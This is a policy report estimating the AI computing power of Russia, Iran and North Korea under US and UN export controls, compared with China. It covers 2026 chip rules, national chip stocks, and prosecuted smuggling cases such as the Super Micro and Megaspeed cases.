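# How far sanctioned states can advance frontier AI under export controls

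## The states, the controls and what a frontier model needs

Russia, Iran and North Korea are the countries that the United States and its allies have tried hardest to keep away from advanced technology. None of them can legally buy the chips that run the leading American artificial intelligence (AI) models. How far they can get depends on the chips they already hold or can smuggle, what China sells or rents to them, the models they can download, copy or steal, and their own engineers. Their progress also matters to the companies that build the most capable (frontier) models, whose freedom to slow down or hold a model back for safety reasons depends partly on how closely others follow.

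China is the natural comparison. It faces controls on chips but no general embargo, and it has gone further in AI than any other state under such controls. Much of what the other three states use also comes from China.

Sanctioned states can face both sanctions and export controls. Sanctions forbid dealings with a country, company or person. Export controls require a licence to sell or transfer listed goods and technology to certain places or users. The two overlap, and the mix differs for each country.

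### The embargoes on Iran, North Korea and Russia

Iran and North Korea face comprehensive sanctions. American law bans almost all trade with them, with exceptions such as food and medicine. The ban on North Korea dates from the start of the Korean War in 1950. For Iran, President Bill Clinton's orders of 1995 expanded earlier measures into a near-total ban on American trade and investment. Neither ban has to mention AI chips specifically, because both cover nearly everything.

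The UN Security Council also has sanctions on both countries, and these bind every member state. Those on North Korea began in October 2006, after its first nuclear test. Resolution 2397, adopted in December 2017, forbids members to supply anything in the customs chapters for machinery and electrical equipment, which include computers and integrated circuits. A Chinese or Malaysian firm that sells North Korea a server therefore breaks UN law as well as American law. An earlier resolution suspended most scientific and technical cooperation with North Korea. But in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored compliance, and the panel closed the following month.

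The UN measures on Iran are narrower. They target nuclear work, missiles and conventional arms but don't generally ban computers, so the limits on Iran's access to AI chips come mostly from American law. The Security Council adopted the measures between 2006 and 2010 and lifted them under the 2015 nuclear deal. They returned in September 2025 after Britain, France and Germany invoked the deal's "snapback" clause, though Russia and China consider the snapback invalid.

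Russia can veto UN Security Council resolutions, so it faces no UN sanctions. But on 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States began to require licences for Russian purchases of controlled electronics, computers and telecommunications goods, with a policy of refusing nearly all of them. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and others adopted similar rules, and the lists grew to include ordinary industrial parts. The countries that make the best chips now have a near-total technology embargo on Russia, but most other countries have not joined it, and many trade with Russia freely.

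### How American chip rules reach a factory in Taiwan

In October 2022 the Biden administration began to require licences for exporting the most powerful AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the arm of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, sets the threshold mainly by a chip's "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly its peak speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, responded with slower chips for Chinese buyers, and BIS has since changed the threshold more than once.

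Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and other firms may assemble the servers in a third country. A rule limited to goods leaving American ports would miss most of this trade. Under the foreign direct product rule, American export law also covers an item made abroad if its maker used certain American technology or software to produce it, or used a plant whose essential equipment derives from American technology. Practically every leading-edge chip factory meets that description. TSMC alone has almost 90% of the world's leading-edge capacity, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank IFP. The rule therefore covers nearly every top AI chip, whoever designed it. The version for advanced chips still applies to shipments anywhere in the world, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's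 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The rule works because TSMC and Nvidia have a great deal to lose by breaking it, but a shell company in a transit country has much less to lose. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five American smuggling prosecutions with 14 defendants in total.

### What changed in 2026

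In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which is one generation behind its Blackwell chips, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News's *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that such licences would be denied with case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must stay below a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 and a set memory speed, its export must not delay supply to American customers, and an American laboratory must have tested it. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States.

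The easier review does not apply to Russia, Iran or North Korea. It covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, and the presumption of denial stands for every other country under an American arms embargo. To prevent other sanctioned states from gaining access through China, the January rule also requires applicants to list any remote users of the chips who are based in, or whose parent company is based in, countries that include Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus and Cuba. This safeguard depends on buyers' willingness to report their own customers.

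Few of the permitted chips seem to have arrived. By 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 H200-class chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to a House committee report that the Associated Press described in *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

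A Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent time on the same chip in a data centre abroad. Since 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies from arms-embargoed countries. These countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Online shops and social networks may still rent chips for their recommendation systems.

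The same rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is American or has an American parent. BIS sees a high risk that chips sent to these countries will be sent on to others.

"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, at one data centre or across several linked ones. An H100, the Nvidia chip the industry uses as a yardstick, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That is tiny for a large Chinese laboratory but could be a sizeable fleet for an Iranian or North Korean customer. A foreign data centre could rent out a few hundred chips without crossing the threshold, although sanctions law might still apply to the deal.

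Congress may add more controls. In early December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding several chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). One of them would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). BIS already presumes denial for chips of that class, so the bill would mainly prevent the administration from approving sales during that period.

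### What goes into a frontier model

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts step by step until the model does its job well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Producing good weights takes computing power (compute), methods, data and people, and export controls affect these very unevenly. Chips are physical, scarce and made in a few factories. American export law generally does not restrict published research or open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. In January 2025 the Biden administration included a control on weights that companies keep private in its AI Diffusion Rule. BIS never enforced that rule, and the November 2026 rule removed the category for weights along with most of the rest.

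Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to make a model, measured in FLOP. It can be estimated as the number of chips, times the peak speed of each, times the share of that speed the run achieves in practice, times the length of the run. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If 10,000 of them work at 35% of peak for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the total is 10^4 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

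This work comes in stages that use chips differently:

- **Pretraining** teaches the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Thousands of chips share one calculation and exchange results constantly, so they need very fast connections and usually sit in one place. This is the hardest stage to carry out with a scattered or smuggled collection of hardware.
- **Later training** turns the result into a useful assistant or agent. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the computer strengthens whatever worked. Generating the attempts takes up a lot of the compute, and separate groups of machines can do that part with little contact between them.
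- **Inference** is running the finished model to get answers or work from it. Each copy needs only enough chips to hold the weights and respond at a reasonable speed, often a single server.

The balance has shifted towards inference, which IFP expects to account for up to two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026. Training compute for frontier models has also grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, a country with one twenty-fifth of the leaders' training compute can train today what the leaders trained two years ago, if it knows the same methods. If its stock of chips doesn't grow, it falls another year behind each year.

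Algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed to reach a given capability, so a fixed set of chips can produce a better model each year. If the requirement fell by two-thirds annually, for example, a training run that needed 9,000 chips would need 1,000 two years later. Leading developers use the same improvements, usually first, so algorithmic progress helps a follower match older frontier models much more than current ones.

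Old and new AI chips differ greatly in speed, so chip counts are usually converted to H100-equivalents (H100e). The *AI Chip Owners* database, kept by the research group Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

The unit leaves out memory and the connections between chips. The H200 counts as one H100e because it has the same peak speed as the H100, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory compared with the H100's 80. A model with 700 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 700 gigabytes, so it fits on a server with eight H200s but not on one with eight H100s.

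### Three measures of distance

"How far behind is Iran?" has at least three answers, depending on what one wants to know.

A state's training lag is the time since the world's leading models were only as capable as the best model the state has trained itself. If the best model Russia has trained itself only matches what the leaders had 30 months earlier, Russia's training lag is 30 months. The measure is less clear when developers train a downloaded model further, because someone else supplied most of the compute.

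Access lag is the same measure for the best model the state can run, whoever made it. If a ministry downloads a strong Chinese model the day it comes out, the state's access lag is that model's lag behind the frontier, even if nobody in the country could have built it. Both lags are longer if the frontier includes models that the leading companies have built but not released.

Running capacity is how much inference a state's chips can do, and so how many copies of a model it can run at once. With the 700-billion-weight model above, 1,000 H200s make 125 servers, each holding one copy. A company with a million H200s could hold 125,000 copies. Each copy can serve many requests at a time, so 125 copies are plenty for an intelligence service that wants help translating or writing malicious code, but very few for a national economy or a research effort running thousands of AI agents in parallel.

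A state can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the others. Access lag can shrink suddenly, because it depends on what others publish or fail to protect. Training lag closes slowly, because training takes a large, well-connected cluster and people who know how to use it. Running capacity depends on the total number of chips a state can obtain, and even a mixed and scattered stock is useful. A country with almost no chips of its own could have an access lag of months, a training lag of many years, and enough running capacity for a few hundred specialists.

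## How much computing power Russia, Iran and North Korea have

Nobody has published a reliable count of the AI chips in Russia, Iran or North Korea. The evidence for Russia consists of company announcements and one national figure of unknown origin. For Iran it consists of promises from officials, and for North Korea, the equipment that its scientists mention in their papers. The evidence for China is much better and provides an example of a careful count.

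### China and the world total

Epoch AI estimates that the leading chip designers have sold chips with a combined capacity of about 20 million H100 equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owns about 5 million of that, mostly in its own TPU chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own more than 70% of the total. They rent much of it out, and OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from companies that do this.

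Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, or about a million H100 equivalents. That figure covers only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers bought openly. It excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds both. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, tried to count every chip China has obtained by any route:

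| Route | H100e (central estimate) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8 to 4.8 million** |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. The smuggling and rental figures come from simulations that draw each uncertain input at random thousands of times, and they change a lot with new reports. Reports of one plot to sell China $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips raised the estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk is confident in the total only to within an order of magnitude.

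Two other figures suggest that ChinaTalk's estimate of roughly 2.8 million is not wildly wrong. In a separate ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino reached about the same number by estimating the computing power that Chinese models need for training and daily use. A reader commenting on the first article cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 manages about one petaflop, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, compared with ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips physically in China, which excludes rented ones. However, the speech is an official claim, and the commenter doesn't specify which chips it covers.

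This kind of count relies on company accounts, court cases and tender documents. Very little of that exists for the other three countries.

### Russia's known clusters

The best-documented Russian AI machines date from before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The largest of these is Chervonenkis, which belongs to the search company Yandex. Yandex's *Supercomputers* lists it as having 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips in 199 servers. The A100 is the generation before the H100 and is worth a little under a third of an H100e by ChinaTalk's conversion, so Chervonenkis comes to about 500 H100e.

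Some press accounts overstate the size of Yandex's system by a factor of eight. Shilov's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs* lists it as having "1,592 nodes", which at eight chips each would be almost 13,000 A100s. Yandex's own page gives 1,592 as the number of chips.

Shilov lists seven Russian machines among the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in June 2023. Three belonged to Yandex, two to Sber (the state-controlled bank that makes the GigaChat models), one to the telecoms company MTS and one to Moscow State University. All seven ran on older Nvidia chips, and Chervonenkis was the fastest. If the other six had matched it, the seven together would have had only about 3,500 H100e, so the real total was lower.

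Chervonenkis alone could perform about 1.5 × 10^24 operations in 100 days at 35% of its peak speed. That is a twentieth of what 10,000 H100s could do in the same time.

Moscow State University has since added MSU-270, which it says has around 100 of the "latest graphics accelerators" and a speed of 400 "AI" petaflops. The university didn't name the manufacturer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russian 400 AI PetaFLOPS Supercomputer for AI Comes Online*. But 400 petaflops across 100 chips is 4 petaflops each, almost exactly the top 8-bit speed Nvidia advertises for the H100. If they are H100s, the university got them after America banned their sale to Russia. The machine is still small, at about 100 H100e.

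The only public figure for all of Russia comes from www1.ru's *AI Market in Russia Lacks Video Cards* (2025), which puts the number of graphics processors (GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI work) in Russian data centres at about 10,000 but does not say who counted them. The article does name its sources for a second figure. Dariy Khalitov, a vice president of the telecoms company Rostelecom, and Alexey Kuznetsov of MTS's cloud business both said that Russia would need 70,000 GPUs by 2030. The article also says that the most common AI chips in Russia are the A100 and the H100. Ten thousand A100s would be about 3,200 H100 equivalents (H100e) and ten thousand H100s would be 10,000, so Russian data centres probably had between 3,200 and 10,000 H100e in early 2025.

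The stock has surely grown since then, but it is hard to say by how much. Spending on AI cloud services gives one rough ceiling. The Russian market for these services reached 65.5 billion roubles in 2025, or about $800 million, according to *Дорогие GPU и новые риски* (2026), an article in the government newspaper Российская газета. Renting an H100 outside Russia cost very roughly $20,000 a year at the time, and at that price the money would have paid for about 40,000 of them. Russian customers probably pay more per chip, and some of the money buys software and support, so the real number of rented chips must be well below that. But the calculation leaves out chips that companies like Sber and Yandex use themselves. Overall, around 10,000 H100e looks like a reasonable estimate for Russia, though anything from 3,000 to 40,000 is possible.

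Chips have also become harder to get. A Russian supplier told customers in October that demand for GPU servers was starting to outrun supply, according to CNews' *«Гигант — Компьютерные системы»: GPU-серверы становятся дефицитом из-за спроса на ИИ* (2026). CNews' *В России зафиксирован почти трехкратный рост стоимости внедрения ИИ* (2026) reports that analysts at MTS's cloud business put the average cost of installing a leading language model at 38.8 million roubles in the summer of 2026, up from 13.7 million in 2025. Leading models have also grown, which may explain some of the rise. Sber has looked to Huawei for chips, but in September Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home, according to Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026).

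Most Russian buyers aren't trying to build large training clusters. For *Что происходит на российском рынке ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026), CNews's analysts interviewed major customers and equipment makers between July and September and found that most wanted balanced systems for running models and agents rather than the biggest GPU clusters. Chips spread over many offices and server rooms suit that purpose well enough, but they would be very hard to pool for pretraining.

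### Power, sites and the ten machines of 2030

Russia has plenty of electricity for its supply of chips. Its data centres had about 2.6 gigawatts of capacity in April 2024, roughly 1% of what the country's power system can generate, according to Computer Weekly's *In conflict*. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server power and cooling, so ten thousand need around 14 megawatts, about 0.5% of Russia's data-centre capacity.

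Large sites are scarcer. Herman Gref, who runs Sber, has said the bank needs a data centre of at least 200 megawatts and ideally 300 to 400. T-Bank, another large lender, has struggled to find sites for two 50-megawatt centres. Kirill Solyev of the IT company Softline says a 60-megawatt site can take three years to find, and that Moscow has only about 50 megawatts of free capacity. The head of one hosting company says new construction rules from March 2025 could lengthen a typical project from five years to seven.

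By the same arithmetic, Sber's 200 megawatts could power about 140,000 H100s, 14 times the national count of early 2025. Sber needs some of that power for ordinary banking, but Russia would still probably run out of chips long before it ran out of electricity, so sites would become the main problem only if it found a way to import hundreds of thousands of chips.

In 2023, a Russian project team called Trusted Infrastructure proposed building up to ten supercomputers by 2030, each with 10,000 to 15,000 H100s, Shilov reported. All ten together would have had 100,000 to 150,000 chips. Shilov put the budget at about $6 billion at 2023 prices, or $40,000 to $60,000 a chip, and thought the cost might fall below $1 billion by 2030.

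There is no public sign that Russia has built any of the ten planned machines. Two years after the plan, the national count was about 10,000 GPUs, only enough for one machine at the bottom of the planned range. In 2025 the telecoms executives said the country needed 70,000, which is also well short of the plan's total, and there is no sign that anyone had ordered them. If Russia builds such a machine by 2030, its H100s will be several generations old.

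### Russian processors and the factories that won't make them

Russia has its own chip designers, but no factory that can make their designs. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the companies MCST and Baikal Electronics designed the Elbrus and Baikal processors, and TSMC made them in Taiwan. TSMC stopped deliveries soon after the invasion. In June 2022 Taiwan banned exports to Russia of nearly all modern processors. The ban's limits, such as a clock speed of 25 megahertz, are low enough to cover chips far weaker than a phone's.

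More than 300,000 finished or half-finished Baikal processors were stranded in Taiwan, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. Moving a design to another manufacturer requires redesigning the chip almost completely. The Russian government considered two Chinese manufacturers, SMIC and Hua Hong, but they were unwilling because they feared American sanctions.

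Baikal may since have found another factory to make its processors. The Russian company Graviton now ships AI servers with a Baikal processor that runs 500 megahertz slower than its original specification. Tom's Hardware's *Russian firm starts shipments of AI systems based on homegrown CPUs* describes this as a likely sign that production has moved from TSMC to another factory, though Baikal may just have slowed the chip to save power or to get more usable chips from each batch.

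Russia's stock of AI chips is whatever it can import, and its own designs add practically nothing in H100 equivalents. Elbrus and Baikal are general-purpose processors (CPUs), which manage a server while other chips do the heavy arithmetic. Graviton's published performance figures match eight Nvidia H100s per server, so a buyer still needs Nvidia chips. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin has said that Russia already makes more than half of the server and storage equipment its data centres need. Even if that is right, putting smuggled Nvidia chips in a Russian-made server does not increase the supply of AI chips.

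### Iran's GPU farm and national platform

Iran's government has announced a lot of AI hardware but has never said how much it has. Its plans centre on a "GPU farm", a data centre full of graphics processors, and a national AI platform to run on it. The official in charge was Hossein Afshin, vice president for science and technology.

In 2021 Iran switched on Simurgh, then its most powerful supercomputer, with a speed of 0.56 petaflops, according to a government figure reported in DCD's *Iran launches its most powerful supercomputer built with black market tech*. Yandex's Chervonenkis, which joined the world supercomputer rankings the same year, is about 38 times as fast.

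Afshin then announced a GPU data centre for 2025, though it was unclear which chips Iran could put in it (DCD's *Iran plans GPU data center to host national AI system*). By February 2025 the plan had grown to three GPU farms, with the first due at a university in May (ANA's *Iran to Launch 3 GPU Farms to Develop AI*, 2025). In August, two months after Iran's 12-day war with Israel, Afshin said that the equipment had arrived and that all the GPUs should be running by late September, though "the country's circumstances" might cause a slight delay (Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September*).

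Iran announced the platform before the farm. Afshin unveiled a prototype in March 2025. Nearly 100 researchers and experts had worked on it with Sharif University of Technology, Iran's leading engineering school. The platform was to include language models and software agents, and to keep working on Iran's domestic network when the government or an enemy cut off the internet. Its builders planned a final release in March 2026, according to Iran International's *Iran unveils national AI platform prototype* (2025). Afshin's office had spent a large part of its resources for the year on GPUs, and 12 universities and almost 20 companies were already using the platform, according to *VP: Robust AI infrastructure put in place in Iran* from CISTC, a government body for scientific cooperation.

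These announcements don't fit together very well. In March 2025 the government credited the platform to a "robust" GPU farm that already existed, according to CISTC's *Iran embarks on AI development with national open-source platform*. In August the same vice president promised to open the national farm in a few weeks. A small cluster at Sharif may have served the prototype while a larger one was on its way, or officials may have announced things early. Hossein Asadi, who represented Sharif in the project, admitted that Iran compared badly with its neighbours on measures of AI development.

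On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a war on Iran, and on 6 April an airstrike hit the information and communication technology centre at Sharif University of Technology. The university said in an open letter that the strike destroyed servers and decades of research data (Sharif University of Technology, 2026). The building had housed the data centre behind the national AI platform, according to Iranian state media reports relayed by The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). Sharif's president, Massoud Tajrishi, said the attack had wiped out the "entire infrastructure", and that the university had been training Persian-language models for two years and had served hundreds of companies (Al Jazeera's *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran’s progress, AI learning*).

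The strike certainly happened. Reporters from the Associated Press and Al Jazeera visited the site, and a Sharif economics professor told the AP that all of the university's web services were down, as Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026) reported. So the centre still had working servers when it was hit. Outsiders cannot check how many AI chip it held, and Tajrishi had reason to stress both how much Sharif had achieved and how much it had lost.

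The damage went well beyond Sharif. By July a senior science ministry official had counted 44 damaged scientific and higher education centres and about $1.9 billion in losses (*US-Israeli attacks damage 44 Iranian scientific centers* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV). If a tenth of those losses were AI servers, at $40,000 a chip, that would be under 5,000 chips. A tenth is a generous guess, since most of the damage must have been to buildings and laboratories.

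A stock of a few hundred to a few thousand H100e before the war would fit all this, but that range is a guess from the size of the projects. The stock could be lower now. The security company Recorded Future judged in *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* that sanctions and isolation had severely limited Iran's AI programme. It also warned that long internet blackouts, one lasting 88 days, had hidden much of what Iran was doing.

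Some work has restarted. In late November Sharif opened a centre for using AI to cut energy waste in industry, according to Press TV's *Sharif University launches energy AI center to boost industrial efficiency* (2026). Such a centre could run on a few servers, so its opening is little evidence of whether Iran has replaced what it lost. Iran already had an energy crisis before the war, which makes a large new data centre harder to run.

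### North Korea's gaming cards

The evidence for North Korea comes mostly from South Korean researchers who read its scientific papers. In June 2026 the Institute for National Security Strategy, a research institute affiliated with South Korea's intelligence service, concluded from such papers that the North can probably now do facial recognition, speech synthesis, voice analysis and visual tracking. According to the Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group that described the report in its AI newsletter, most of the hardware dates from 2016 to 2018 or consists of smuggled second-hand chips.

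South Korean press reports in November 2025 had named one of the cards as an Nvidia GeForce "RTX 2700". Nvidia has never sold a card with that number, and most likely someone swapped two digits of RTX 2070, a gaming card that went on sale in October 2018. Resolution 2397 had banned exports of such cards to North Korea ten months earlier, so any RTX 2070 in the country arrived in breach of UN sanctions.

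The RTX 2070 is a gaming card with 8 gigabytes of memory and about 6% of the 8-bit speed of an H100, so 16 of them make one H100e. The example model with 700 billion weights would need at least 88 of these cards, and it would run slowly because they lack the fast connections that data-centre chips use to work together. The card is adequate for training a small model to recognise faces, which is the kind of work that North Korean scientists publish.

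No one has published a count. A thousand such cards would make about 60 H100e and ten thousand about 600, so the total seems to be roughly tens or hundreds of H100e. But the papers come from universities. North Korea's hackers and weapons designers don't publish, and they would probably get any better chips first.

### The four countries side by side

China's chips, including those it rents, have roughly 280 times the computing capacity of Russia's. Russia has perhaps ten times as much capacity as Iran had before the war, and Iran had perhaps ten times as much as North Korea. Only the estimate for China has a proper range.

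These stocks are still useful. If Russia has 10,000 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and a copy of the 700-billion-weight model takes two servers of eight chips, Russia could run about 600 copies at once if the chips did nothing else. A thousand such chips in Iran could run about 60. A thousand RTX 2070s in North Korea have enough memory for 11 copies, which would run slowly.

| | H100e, order of magnitude | What the figure rests on | What is missing |
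|---|---|---|---|
| World | 20 million | Chip makers' sales | Smaller chip makers; chips that have failed |
| Google alone | 5 million | Sales, accounts and capital spending | Little |
| China | 2.8 million (1.8 to 4.8 million), about 1 million of it rented abroad | Company accounts, smuggling reports, simulations | Firm data on smuggled and rented chips |
| Russia | 10,000 (perhaps 3,000 to 40,000) | Older company clusters, one unattributed national count from 2025, cloud spending | Purchases since 2022 by Sber, Yandex and the military |
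| Iran | Hundreds to a few thousand before April 2026; unknown since | Officials' announcements and the scale of the projects | Any chip count or model number; what survived the war |
| North Korea | Tens to hundreds | Cards named in academic papers | Any chip count; everything outside universities |

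## Smuggled chips: the routes and the numbers

Smuggled chips make up about a sixth of ChinaTalk's count for China, and probably a much larger share of what Russia, Iran and North Korea have. Nvidia started selling the H100 after the embargoes on all three had begun, so almost every H100 in those countries got there in breach of American export rules. The sellers may not have broken their own countries' laws. India's trade rules allow companies to export AI servers to Russia, and Chinese law doesn't forbid the sale of restricted Nvidia chips inside China.

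### From the server maker to the buyer

Smuggling usually starts with an apparently ordinary sale. A company in a country that can legally buy advanced chips orders servers and declares that it will use them itself. It may be a shell company with little more than an address, or a real cloud business with a data centre and paying customers. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that shell companies tend to buy small numbers of chips from resellers, while a cloud business can order thousands from server makers and send some of them on.

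A freight company then repacks and mislabels the goods. Chinese sellers have told reporters about shipments labelled as tea or toys. Brokers find the final buyer and arrange payment. If the manufacturer or the American government asks to see the servers, the front company has to present lookalikes.

The case against three men linked to the American server maker Super Micro includes most of these steps. In March 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged Wally Liaw, who co-founded the company; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker. The office's allegations appear in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

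Liaw and Chang allegedly arranged for a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers in its own name. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, sent them to its site in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm put them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025, the only period for which prosecutors give a figure.

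Super Micro audited Company-1 in August 2025, and the defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replica servers for the auditors. They reused some of them for a later Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas. An inspector who only counted machines and read serial numbers might have missed the fraud, but switching the servers on would have exposed it.

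Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October, according to Freifeld's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The four counts include conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods out of the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea establishes Sun's guilt but doesn't settle the case against the others, and the $2.5 billion is still the prosecutors' figure. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026), and is awaiting trial. Chang is a fugitive.

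Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is harder to judge because it has a real business. It bought Nvidia servers to rent out to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026), and American rules generally allowed such rentals. By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips for $4.6 billion or more. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at the Megaspeed sites it checked. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but some may have been in storage or at other sites.

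On 8 December prosecutors added Sam Shao, a Chinese electronics executive, to the Super Micro case. This appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling, according to Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026). Shao allegedly paid for Nvidia servers for Megaspeed and its customers, some of which had ties to the Chinese military, and arranged their shipment to China. He, too, is a fugitive, according to Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026). Prosecutors also allege that Liaw told a broker to buy more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese front company and ship them to Megaspeed, according to Farrell's *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (2026). No court has tested the allegations about Megaspeed,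 and prosecutors have not accused Nvidia of taking part.

Nvidia's account changed shortly before the new charges. On 1 December its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told two House committees in writing that Megaspeed had not diverted chips "to the best of my knowledge". His statement to the Senate two days later said only that he "did not believe" it was doing so, according to Hanson's *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (2026). At the Senate hearing he also acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). He had said for years that there was no evidence of this.

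### How Epoch AI reaches 660,000

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines two estimates, one based on known cases of chips leaving legal trade and the other on the market for smuggled chips inside China.

The list of known cases has 12 entries totaling about 282,000 H100e. Nearly 90% of that comes from two cases, Super Micro (about 141,000) and Megaspeed (111,000). Both figures are uncertain. The Super Micro entry covers all $2.5 billion of servers, but prosecutors specifically trace only $510 million of that to China, which would be about 29,000 H100e. The Megaspeed entry is based on the gap of 50,000 chips and the assumption that 80% of them were Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100e. A much smaller entry, 1,776 H100s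 diverted by a company called Hao Global, is better supported because it comes from a plea deal.

Epoch AI allows for these doubts. It assumes that somewhere between half and all of the Super Micro servers went to China, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It also makes a general reduction for inaccurate reports. Then it divides what is left by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has come to light:

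total smuggled = chips in known cases that reached China ÷ detection rate

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. The researchers used a median of 25% with a 90% range of 10 to 80%, though a footnote gives the range as 10 to 60%. They based these figures partly on detection rates for other crimes, which are about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud.

The median of this first estimate is 530,000 H100e. A quarter of that is about 132,000, so the allowances for doubtful cases cut the original 282,000 by about half. The table shows the results for both starting figures at different detection rates.

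| Detection rate | Starting from all 282,000 H100e | Starting from 132,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 530,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 220,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 165,000 |

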